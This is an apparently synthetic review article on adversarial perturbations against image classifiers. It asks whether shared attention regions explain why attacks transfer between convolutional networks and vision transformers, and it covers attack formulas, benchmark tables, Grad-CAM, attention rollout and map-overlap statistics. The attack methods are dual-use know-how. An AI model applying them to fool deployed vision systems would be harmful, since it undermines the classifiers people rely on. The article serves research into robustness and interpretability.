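# Attention maps, shared sensitive regions and the transfer of adversarial perturbations between model families

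## Adversarial perturbations, transfer and the shared-region hypothesis

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, models that take in a picture and return a label such as "goldfinch" or "school bus". A person usually doesn't notice the change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) discusses an earlier finding that classifiers with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same perturbed image. In these cases, the perturbation is said to transfer to models that were not used to make it.

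Researchers still dispute why adversarial perturbations transfer between models. One explanation is that different models depend on the same parts of an image. An attention map is a heat map that scores how much each area of an image counts in a model's decision, and the maps of two models often highlight similar areas. If two classifiers both recognize a goldfinch by its head, a change that disrupts the head for one may disrupt it for the other. This explanation is most interesting for models that have little else in common, such as convolutional networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs), the two main families of image classifier.

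### How an attack finds a perturbation

A classifier comes with a loss function J(x, y), a number that grows as the model's output for image x moves away from the correct label y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model. An attack leaves the model alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, write the task as a constrained maximisation:

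$$\max_{x'} \; J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here x is the original image and x′ the perturbed one. The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget ε is the limit on that change. An ordinary digital image stores each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight levels in either direction, and 16/255 by up to sixteen. The budget does not limit how many pixels change.

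Changes this small can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this effect with a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attack moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at 8/255 the total moves by roughly 4,700 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

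For a deep network the gradient of the loss, ∇J, takes the place of the weights. It gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The original method takes one step of full size ε along the sign of the gradient. The iterative version takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

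The clipping operation pulls back any value that exceeds the budget. A second clipping keeps all values between 0 and 255 so that the result is a valid image (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). Nearly all later work adds momentum and random input transformations. Momentum carries a fading sum of earlier gradients into each new step, which steadies the direction. The random transformations resize and pad the image before each gradient calculation, so that the perturbation depends less on one exact view.

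### Testing the perturbation on another model

An attack uses the internals of a surrogate model to compute a perturbation, which researchers then test on a target model. The perturbation transfers if it succeeds on a target that was not used to make it. Researchers usually measure transfer by the attack success rate, the percentage of test images on which the perturbation causes the target to make an error.

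That definition leaves the choice of denominator open. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, divides by the number of perturbed images. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) counts only the images that fooled the surrogate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 perturbed images fool the surrogate, 200 of those also fool the target, and another 50 fool only the target. The benchmark's formula gives 25% and the survey's gives 50%. The two results are close when an attack fools its surrogate almost every time, as most modern attacks do.

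A pure transfer test also differs from a query attack, in which the attacker sends trial images to the target and uses its output scores, or only its labels, to adjust the perturbation. The success of a query attack depends on those outputs and on how many the attacker may collect. A transfer attack uses no outputs from the target, so if its perturbations work better than random noise of the same size, the surrogate and the target must have something in common. Therefore, only the pure transfer test bears on whether the models share sensitive regions.

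For the benchmark, Wang and colleagues made perturbations for 1,000 images on ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, with a budget of 16/255. The iterative attacks used ten steps of 1.6/255. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are also CNNs, while ViT and Swin are transformers.

| Attack (success rate, %) | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
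| Iterative sign steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| With momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| With momentum and random inputs | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 |

Iterating makes the attack almost perfect on its own surrogate but less effective on every other model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the perturbation exploits details that only ResNet-50 has. Transfer to the transformers is lower throughout, but the gap between families is sometimes small. Under plain iteration, Inception-v3, a CNN like the surrogate, is barely easier to fool than Swin. The strongest input-transformation attack in the same benchmark reaches 90.6% on ViT from the same surrogate, using transformation operators and random perturbations rather than attention maps. Perturbations can therefore transfer between families, but what makes them transfer is still an open question.

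### How the two families process an image

A CNN slides small filters over the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge, and the next layer applies filters to those responses. A unit in the first layer may depend on a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, and a unit in the next layer on a 5 × 5 patch. The patch a unit depends on is its receptive field. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains that each extra layer adds to the field's size, while sub-sampling (for example, keeping only every second position) multiplies it.

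The nominal receptive field is larger than the area a unit mainly responds to. Pixels near its centre can influence the unit along many more paths through the network than pixels at its edge, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. Luo and colleagues show that with n stacked layers the effective field grows only with the square root of n, while the nominal field grows linearly, so even deep in a CNN a unit responds mainly to its own neighbourhood.

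A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches. In the design introduced by *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020), a 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds a code for its position, and puts one extra vector at the front, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. After the last layer, the model predicts the label from the class token alone.

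In between, the vectors exchange information through self-attention. Each vector produces a query q, a key k and a value v. The model compares every query with every key and turns the results into weights,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\big(q k^{\top} / \sqrt{D_h}\big)$$

where D_h is the length of a query and the softmax makes each row of A sum to one. Each vector then receives a sum of all the values, weighted by its row. These self-attention weights record how much each patch draws on each other patch, and the class token's row records how much it draws on every patch, which is why researchers are tempted to read it as an attention map. There are many such rows to choose from. The base model runs 12 attention operations, or heads, in each of its 12 layers, so one image produces 144 tables of weights.

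In practice, CNNs and vision transformers differ in how early in the network distant parts of an image can interact. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how far across the image each attention head reaches. Even in the transformer's lowest layers, some heads draw on nearby patches and others on the whole image, whereas the early layers of a CNN can only work locally. However, large transformers trained on ImageNet alone, without first training on a bigger dataset, did not learn to attend locally in their early layers. When Raghu and colleagues compared internal activations, the early CNN layers most resembled the transformer's local heads, and the final third of the transformer did not closely resemble any part of the CNN. Given these differences, it is far from obvious that the two families should be vulnerable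 in the same parts of an image.

### Four claims in one hypothesis

The shared-region hypothesis holds that perturbations transfer because models are sensitive in the same parts of the image. A sensitive region is a part of the image where small changes alter a model's loss strongly. Put that way it sounds like a single proposition, but the research that appeals to it relies on four:

1. Attention maps locate sensitive regions.
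2. These regions overlap across model families.
3. The amount of overlap predicts the amount of transfer.
4. Aiming a perturbation at the overlap improves its transfer.

Each can be true while the next is false, so evidence for one cannot stand in for evidence for another.

Researchers more often assume than test that attention maps locate sensitive regions. Dong and colleagues, who gave an early version of the argument, write that a perturbed image is highly correlated with the surrogate's "discriminative region or gradient", as if the two were interchangeable. The gradient measures how a small change to the image affects the loss. An attention map may instead come from activations or self-attention weights, and a high score on these doesn't necessarily mean that changing the region would affect the loss. Even if every map were perfect, the sensitive regions of two models might not overlap.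 A CNN's map could correctly mark the goldfinch's wing while a transformer's map correctly marks the head and the branch.

Dong and colleagues show that three normally trained models have similar maps, but all three are CNNs. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) compares across families, overlaying response maps from the early features of a CNN and a ViT on the same input images. The two models often emphasised partially overlapping regions around the object. That is a judgement by eye about the strength of early responses, which may not closely track the sensitivity of the final loss.

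Overlap could also exist without predicting transfer. If every pair of models overlapped on the bird to about the same degree, overlap could not distinguish the pairs with 7% transfer from the pairs with 36%. Even where two models overlap, fooling them may require different changes to the same pixels. The evidence that overlap predicts transfer comes mostly from comparing groups of models. Dong and colleagues found that four defended models had attention maps unlike those of the normally trained CNNs, and argued that this difference largely accounts for the defended models' resistance to transferred perturbations. Conversely, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) says that adversarially trained models, meaning models that saw perturbed images during training, come to rely on the same meaningful regions, and that this creates a shared vulnerability. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle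 and Rotation* (2023) makes a weaker claim, that differing heat maps "could potentially limit" transfer.

These contrasts are hard to interpret because adversarial training changes much besides the map. Transfer also works better in one direction than in the other, although the overlap between two regions is the same in both directions. Goodfellow and colleagues reported an example in 2014 with two networks for handwritten digits. Perturbations made on the ordinary network gave the adversarially trained one an error rate of 19.6%, while those made on the adversarially trained network gave the ordinary one an error rate of 40.9%. The simplest reading is that the adversarially trained network was harder to fool whatever the source of the perturbations, which overlap scores do not measure.

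A rival account explains transfer without shared regions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the decision boundaries of different kinds of model, the surfaces where the predicted label changes, lie very close together in both harmless and adversarial directions. A perturbation that goes far enough past one boundary will therefore probably cross the other. The paper also describes a variant of the handwritten-digit data on which perturbations did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, so perturbations do not always transfer between two models, even when both are accurate and both are vulnerable to them.

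Attack designers care about the practical claim that aiming at the overlap helps. Wu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention*, use attention to steer a perturbation towards features that diverse architectures are likely to rely on, and report better transfer between ImageNet classifiers. Without feedback from the target, such an attack can only assume that the overlap exists. Dong and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same premise. Their method averages the gradient over slightly shifted copies of the image, so that the perturbation is less tied to the surrogate's own region, and their best attack fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average. In the 2026 benchmark, adding this method to the momentum attack raised success on DiffPure, a defence that cleans the image before classification, from 13.3% to 32.3%.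 On ViT, success rose only from 14.5% to 15.3%, and on Swin it fell from 28.1% to 19.0%. The ViT and Swin results are only weak evidence against mismatched regions being the main obstacle between families, because Dong and colleagues shift the image by at most ten pixels, too few to bridge regions that lie far apart.

Concentrating a perturbation on the shared region can fail to improve transfer even where overlap predicts transfer. Overlap and transfer might both result from a common cause, such as similar training, in which case targeting the overlap would not help. Confining the perturbation can also weaken it. If the shared region in the earlier linear model covers a quarter of the image and has weights twice the average, a perturbation confined to that region shifts the total by ε × 2m × n/4, half of what the full perturbation achieves. The attack cannot make up the difference by changing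 the pixels in the region more, because each is already at its limit.

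## How attention maps are computed for convolutional networks and transformers

An attack that targets a shared region first needs a map of it. Researchers call several kinds of heat map "attention maps". Some record which patches a transformer draws on, and others estimate how much each area adds to the score for a class. Both differ from the input gradient that an attack follows.

### Grad-CAM on a convolutional network

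Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is the usual choice for CNNs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from the last convolutional layer, where units respond to things like object parts but still have a position in the image. The layer outputs a stack of channels, and each channel A^k is a small grid of numbers showing how strongly one filter responds at each position.

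The method takes the score y^c for one class c, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities, and computes its gradient with respect to every number in the stack. Averaging the gradients over a channel's Z positions gives the channel a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The weight is positive if stronger responses in that channel tend to raise the class score. The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero by the ReLU function:

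$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Take two channels on a 2 × 2 grid. If the gradients in the first channel are 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, its weight is their average, 0.5. Let the second channel's weight be −0.2. Then

$$0.5\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{bmatrix}-0.2\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1.0&-0.2\\0.5&-0.6\end{bmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\;\mathrm{ReLU}\;}\;\begin{bmatrix}1.0&0\\0.5&0\end{bmatrix}$$

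The left half of the image supports the class and the right half gets a score of zero. A final step enlarges the grid to the size of the image. For VGG-16 the grid is 14 × 14, so each cell corresponds to a 16 × 16 pixel block of a 224 × 224 image, although the units in that cell respond to a wider area.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those positions probably belong to other categories, and they found that keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. This makes sense for finding the goldfinch, but it discards information that is useful for an attack. The −0.6 at the bottom right marks a place where a stronger response in the second channel would lower the class score, and the finished map has a zero there. The averaging step also loses information, since the first channel's gradient was four times as large at the top left as at the top right.

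In many CNNs, including ResNets, the classifier averages each channel over all positions and applies one linear layer to the averages. Selvaraju and colleagues show that Grad-CAM then reduces to an older method, class activation mapping, which splits the class score into a share for each position. The gradient of the score is the same at every position in a channel, so all the variation in the map comes from the activations. The map shows where the channels respond, but not where changing the last layer's features would move the score most.

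### Self-attention weights and rollout

The simplest map for a vision transformer is the class token's row of self-attention weights in the last layer, averaged over the heads. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe their transformer map this way in *Latent Danger Zone*, and use Grad-CAM for the CNN they combine it with. For the base vision transformer with 16 × 16 pixel patches, computing the map means averaging 12 rows, dropping the class token's weight on itself and arranging the other 196 weights on a 14 × 14 grid. The model already computes the attention weights when it classifies the image, so the map takes almost no extra computation.

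A map made only from attention weights also leaves out most of the network. It ignores the values, so it can highlight a patch that has a large weight but adds little because its value is tiny. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, call it myopic to reduce an attention head to its weights, and point out that the map excludes the other layers. The map also doesn't depend on the class, because the model computes every class score from the same token. An image's map for "goldfinch" is therefore identical to its map for "school bus".

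There is a further problem with position. By the last layer, the vector that started as a patch of branch may contain a good deal of information about the bird, because every earlier layer has mixed the patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Each layer of a transformer adds its update to the vector that was already there. Rollout represents this with an identity matrix I, gives the old vector and the update equal shares, and multiplies the results from layer to layer:

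$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

Here A_ℓ is the matrix of self-attention weights in layer ℓ, averaged over heads, and the map is the class token's row of the final R. In a two-layer example, suppose that in the first layer patch b attends only to patch a and the class token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the class token attends only to patch b. The last-layer map puts all its weight on b, while rollout assigns a quarter to a, a quarter to b, and half to the class token.

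That corrects for mixing only if information moves in proportion to the attention weights. In a real network, the update may be much smaller or larger than the vector it is added to. Rollout still ignores the values and the class. Chefer and colleagues add that it cannot separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, so contributions that should cancel can add up to a high score. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of propagation through the attention weights, which need not match exactly how the model's internal vectors evolve. The method also needs a class token that attends to the whole image. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) benchmarked 13 map methods on eight models and could apply rollout to only one of seven transformer variants.

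### Class-specific maps for transformers

Chefer and colleagues work backwards from the output instead. Their method, a form of relevance propagation, gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and every other class 0, then passes the relevance down through the layers. Each unit i divides its relevance among its inputs j according to how much each contributed:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'i}}\, R_i$$

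where x_j is the input's value, w_{ji} its weight, and both sums include only positive products. If a unit has relevance 1 and its inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, they receive 0.75, 0.25 and nothing. Attention layers need an extra normalisation, because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the image, and the total would otherwise drift.

In each block b the method multiplies the relevance of every self-attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. It discards negative products, averages over heads and adds the identity matrix:

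$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^{+}$$

Multiplying these tables across blocks, as in rollout, gives a map that reflects the class, the values and the layers outside attention. The map still omits negative contributions and cannot distinguish pixels within the same 16 × 16 patch.

Grad-CAM also works on a transformer if one arranges the patch vectors on a grid and treats each vector component as a channel. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token, so the patch vectors there have zero gradient and the map is blank. "Grad-CAM on a ViT" can mean different computations in different papers. Chefer and colleagues got their best results by using the class token's row in the last attention layer as the feature map, while Nishankar and colleagues use the patch vectors of the final block. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble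 Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies Grad-CAM to both model families, which removes one source of difference between the maps.

### Contribution and sensitivity

The plain input gradient does not need these constructions. One can compute it for a class score or the loss, in the same way for a CNN and a transformer. Its meaning is clearest in a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where pixel i contributes wᵢxᵢ to the output and the sensitivity to that pixel is wᵢ. Changing the pixel by δ changes the output by wᵢδ, whatever its original value.

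Let f be the score for "goldfinch", with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A white pixel with weight 0.5 contributes 0.5 to the score, and a black pixel with weight −3 contributes nothing. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can darken the white pixel, which lowers the score by 0.016, or brighten the black one, which lowers it by 0.094. The pixel with no contribution does six times the damage. (Had its weight been +3, the model would be just as sensitive to it, but the attack could not use it to lower the score, because a black pixel can't get any darker.)

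Contribution also depends on which colour counts as zero. Many networks subtract the average colour of the training images, so a medium grey contributes nothing and black contributes something. The choice of zero does not affect the sensitivity. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) draws the same distinction between sensitivity and contribution for linear models. In these models the gradient equals the weights, while integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one, reduces to gradient times input.

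Grad-CAM and relevance propagation produce contribution maps, since both multiply some measure of influence by the activations the image produced. Self-attention weights are only mixing proportions and measure neither influence nor activations.

Contribution and sensitivity are related in practice. A ReLU unit that does not respond to the image passes no gradient back, so areas where few units respond often have low sensitivity as well as low contribution. Contribution maps can therefore give some indication of where the sensitive regions are, but their accuracy has to be tested experimentally.

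### Testing whether the maps are faithful

A map is faithful if the areas it highlights are the ones that drive the model's output. As a minimal test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and checked whether the maps changed. If a map looks the same for the trained and randomized networks, it cannot depend on anything the network learned. The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM.

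Some results fell in between. For Inception-v3, gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks had been scrambled, although the signs of the scores were no longer related to those in the original map. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same outline for an early form of relevance propagation on a VGG network. The outline comes from the image, and Adebayo and colleagues found that a simple edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures. Two models can therefore have similar maps of the same photograph without having learned anything in common. Passing the test proves only that a map depends on the weights, not that it picks out the right areas.

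To test whether an attention map shows the regions a network relies on, researchers hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and compared the drop in the class score with the Grad-CAM map. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. They reasonably presented this as an improvement on the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, but the relationship is still weak.

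Chefer and colleagues ran a similar test on a base-size ViT with the ImageNet validation images. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels in order of relevance and averaged the model's accuracy. If a map is good, accuracy should fall sharply when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first and stay high when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first.

| Map of the ViT | Accuracy, highest first (%, lower is better) | Accuracy, lowest first (%, higher is better) |
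|---|---|---|
| Self-attention weights, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Relevance propagation (Chefer and colleagues) | 17.03 | 54.16 |

In a test run by the inventors of relevance propagation, their method performed best of the four on the transformer, and Grad-CAM, the standard method for CNNs, performed worst. A later comparison, *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026), also favored relevance propagation over rollout. It removed the 196 patches of each image one at a time and scored rollout at 0.2685 and relevance propagation at 0.3404, where higher is more faithful. On a two-class test with VOC images, the gap was wider, with rollout at 0.1481 and relevance propagation at 0.4030.

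The debate over whether self-attention explains anything began earlier, with language models. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) repeats the main objection, that a token can receive high attention without affecting the final class. *There is More to Attention* (2025) supports the view that attention can serve as one explanation among several, and tries to improve the maps by statistical filtering. The numbers above fit a moderate view, since they show that rollout is clearly informative, but clearly less so than a method that takes the class into account.

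Removal tests have their own weakness, because the result depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested classifiers for defects in semiconductor wafers. When they filled the removed areas with zeros, rollout on a small ViT scored 0.211, and Grad-CAM on two CNNs and a Swin transformer scored between 0.432 and 0.525 (lower is better). When they blurred the areas instead, the order reversed. Jia and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a property of the model, the map method and the type of change together. An adversarial perturbation is a third type of change, and it differs greatly from the other two because it leaves every pixel within a few levels of its original value.

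A map that falls neatly on the object doesn't settle the matter either. Nishankar and colleagues found that, for CNNs and most transformers, Grad-CAM and a close relative score best at placing their peak inside a box drawn around the object. Using a stricter pixel-level measure, they showed that this advantage came largely from the box test being too easy. They also found that rankings of methods established on CNNs don't carry over reliably to transformers. Rollout's maps stayed stable under small changes to the image but located objects poorly.

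### Maps of perturbed images

Selvaraju and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps of the perturbed image still highlighted the right places for the two animals, which they presented as evidence that the method is robust to adversarial noise. The result also shows that a model can make a confident mistake while its maps for the original classes stay in the same places.

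Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, built an attack called A-SAGE that corrupts a transformer's prediction and its attention pattern at once. It raises the classification loss, spreads the self-attention weights more evenly, and shifts relevance to the background from the patches that originally had the most. On the models used to make the perturbations, the cosine similarity between relevance maps before and after the attack clustered around zero, meaning the two maps were essentially unrelated.

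The extra terms also improved transfer. With a DeiT transformer as surrogate, they raised the average success rate from 75.97% to 83.01% on transformers and from 30.62% to 39.90% on CNNs. But the benefit depends heavily on the surrogate. Perturbations that A-SAGE made on ViT-B fooled ResNet-50 only 21.6% of the time, compared with 35.0% for a plain momentum attack using the same surrogate.

Zheng and colleagues say that the false map transfers along with the wrong label, but they support this only with example images. In one of them, a perturbation made on ViT-B causes that model to label a cup of espresso "eggnog" and shifts its attention to the froth. A second transformer gives a different wrong label, and its attention drifts into the background. A third labels the image "face powder" and attends to the smooth round surface. If anything, this example shows that one perturbation can fool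 three models while shifting their attention to different regions.

### What a map reveals about small changes

For a small budget ε, the most that an attack can raise the loss J by changing only the pixels in a region S is approximately

$$\Delta J_S \approx \epsilon \sum_{i \in S} \left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

so long as no pixel runs into black or white. This sum is what an attention map would have to track in order to locate sensitive regions. It differs from a class map in one more respect. Suppose the model gives the goldfinch photograph a probability of 0.9 for "goldfinch" and 0.1 for "canary". For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is then

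$$\nabla J = 0.1\,\big(\nabla y^{\text{canary}} - \nabla y^{\text{goldfinch}}\big)$$

A map computed only for "goldfinch" does not show which areas could easily be made to look more like a canary, and these matter as much as areas that could be made to look less like a goldfinch.

The closest thing to a direct check of the link between attention and sensitivity comes from text, where Abnar and Zuidema compared attention scores for words with input gradients. In a small model that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural, the average rank correlation was 0.46 for the last layer's self-attention weights and 0.54 for rollout. In a sentiment classifier, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.13. These figures may not carry over to image patches, but they suggest that the link can be fairly strong in one model and almost absent in another.

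Li and colleagues, like Dong and colleagues, treat attention maps and loss gradients as interchangeable. They state their central hypothesis as an overlap between the attention responses of CNNs and ViTs, but formalize it as an overlap between the models' loss gradients. An attention map is reasonable evidence of where a model finds support for a label, to within a block of pixels. It does not show which way to change those pixels or how far the loss would rise, and low-scoring areas may still be sensitive. A researcher could test whether a map locates sensitive regions by perturbing high-scoring and low-scoring areas of equal size separately, with the same budget, and comparing the rise in the surrogate's loss.

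## How far the attention maps of different models agree

The shared-region hypothesis requires sensitive regions to overlap across model families. Attacks such as Attack on Attention rely on different models having similar heat maps, but agreement between two maps is easy to overstate. If a photograph shows a single goldfinch, the maps of two accurate classifiers will usually look alike because both highlight the bird, whether or not the same change to the image would fool both models.

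### Putting two maps on one scale

Maps from different models rarely have the same resolution or units. For a 224 × 224 image, Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 gives a 7 × 7 grid, while a base vision transformer has 14 × 14 patches. Self-attention weights sum to one, Grad-CAM scores have no fixed upper limit, and some methods also produce negative scores. To make maps comparable, *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) enlarges each map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, sets negative scores to zero, rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1, and divides by the total so that the map sums to one.

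Enlarging a 7 × 7 grid produces 50,176 pixel scores from only 49 measurements, so a significance test that treats the pixels as independent will greatly overstate the evidence. Rescaling makes every score depend on the map's peak, so if one cell scores far above the rest, their scores all shrink towards zero.

Researchers often turn the map into a region by applying a threshold. In their attack, Zou and colleagues keep every pixel that scores at least 0.6. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) use a threshold of two thirds in *Everywhere Attack*. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) instead fix the area in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, keeping the top 5%, 15% or 25% of pixels.

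### Measuring agreement

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions A and B by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that do not touch. Cosine similarity needs no threshold. It treats the maps P and Q as two long lists of scores and measures the angle between them:

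$$\cos(P,Q) = \frac{\sum_u P_u Q_u}{\sqrt{\sum_u P_u^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_u Q_u^2}}$$

Rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks, so it is not affected by how peaked a map is.

How closely two attention maps seem to agree depends heavily on the measure. For example, suppose a photograph is divided into ten areas, five on the goldfinch and five in the background, and every background area has a score of zero in both maps.

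| Area of the bird | Head | Throat | Wing | Back | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of model 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Map of model 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The choice of threshold can change the reported overlap between the same two attention maps from none to complete. At a threshold of 0.6, the first map's region covers the bird's head and throat, the second map's region covers its wing and back, and the intersection over union (IoU) is 0. At 0.45, the regions share the throat and wing, and the IoU is 0.5. At 0.25, both regions cover the whole bird, and the IoU is 1.

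The other measures do not show clearly whether the two maps agree. Cosine similarity is 0.78 and rank correlation over all ten areas is 0.88, but rank correlation over the five areas of the bird alone is only 0.10. Nearly all the agreement comes from both models giving the background a low score.

Thresholding the scores also causes a problem when one map is more diffuse than the other. Stefani and colleagues found that CNN maps tend to be more diffuse than transformer maps, so the same threshold tends to select a larger region for the CNN. If the transformer's region covers 10% of the image and lies entirely inside a CNN region that covers 30%, the IoU is only 0.33. Fixing the area of the regions, as Re Depaolini and Hasson do, avoids this difference in size.

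### Overlap by chance

An IoU means little without a baseline. If two models' regions each cover 20% of the image and their positions are unrelated, a pixel in one region has a 20% chance of lying in the other. On average, the regions then share 0.2 × 0.2, or 4% of the image. Together they cover 20 + 20 − 4 = 36%, so the expected IoU is about 4/36, or 0.11.

Now suppose that both regions lie at random inside a bird that fills 40% of the image. Each covers half the bird, so they share about a quarter of it, which is 10% of the image, and together they cover 30%. The expected overlap is about 0.33. More generally, if each region takes up a fraction p of the area available to it, the result is

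$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p}{2-p}$$

For the object that fills 40% of the image, this gives:

| Area of each region (% of the image) | Chance IoU, anywhere in the image | Chance IoU, inside the object |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.14 | 0.45 |

These figures are slightly low for real maps, whose regions are compact blobs. Some pairs of blobs miss each other and others nearly coincide, and the close matches raise the average because IoU grows faster than the shared area. Two models that found the object and then picked parts of it at random would have an IoU above 0.4 between the top quarters of their maps, although 0.4 may look like good agreement in a figure.

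To test whether two models rely on the same parts of an object, a researcher should measure how far their maps agree inside the object. It is also useful to compute a shuffled baseline by comparing one model's map of a photograph with the other model's map of a different photograph. This removes the agreement that comes from photographers putting their subject near the centre, but not the agreement that comes from both models finding the subject.

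### Comparisons of heat maps

A comparison needs a ceiling as well as a chance baseline, since even two copies of one model may have different maps. Re Depaolini and Hasson measured such a ceiling in their study of how people judge the authenticity of AI-generated images. They froze six pretrained CNNs and trained a small network on top of each to predict the human ratings. They repeated the training ten times per architecture, with different random starts and data splits, and compared the ten maps for each image. Then they averaged the ten maps and compared the averages across architectures.

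Retrained copies of one architecture typically gave stable maps. Across architectures, agreement was generally weak, even between models that predicted the ratings equally well. All six architectures were CNNs, so weak agreement between a CNN and a transformer need not come from the difference between families. The gap between agreement within and across architectures is probably somewhat exaggerated, since the copies shared a frozen network, which made their maps more likely to agree. Authenticity also has no obvious location in an image, so there was no common object, such as a goldfinch, for the maps to center on.

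Stefani and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a base-size vision transformer (ViT) and a Vision Mamba, which processes the patches as a sequence without self-attention, on birds, chest X-rays and faces. They mainly compared the models' maps with human gaze, recorded with eye trackers. On the X-rays, the Vision Mamba maps and the radiologist's gaze scored 0.82 on a measure of distributional overlap for which 1 means identical maps, but their Pearson correlation was −0.01. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the model found the right region but did not weight it as the radiologist did. However, two maps that both spread their scores widely could produce a similar pair of numbers, so a high overlap score on its own is weak evidence of a shared focus.

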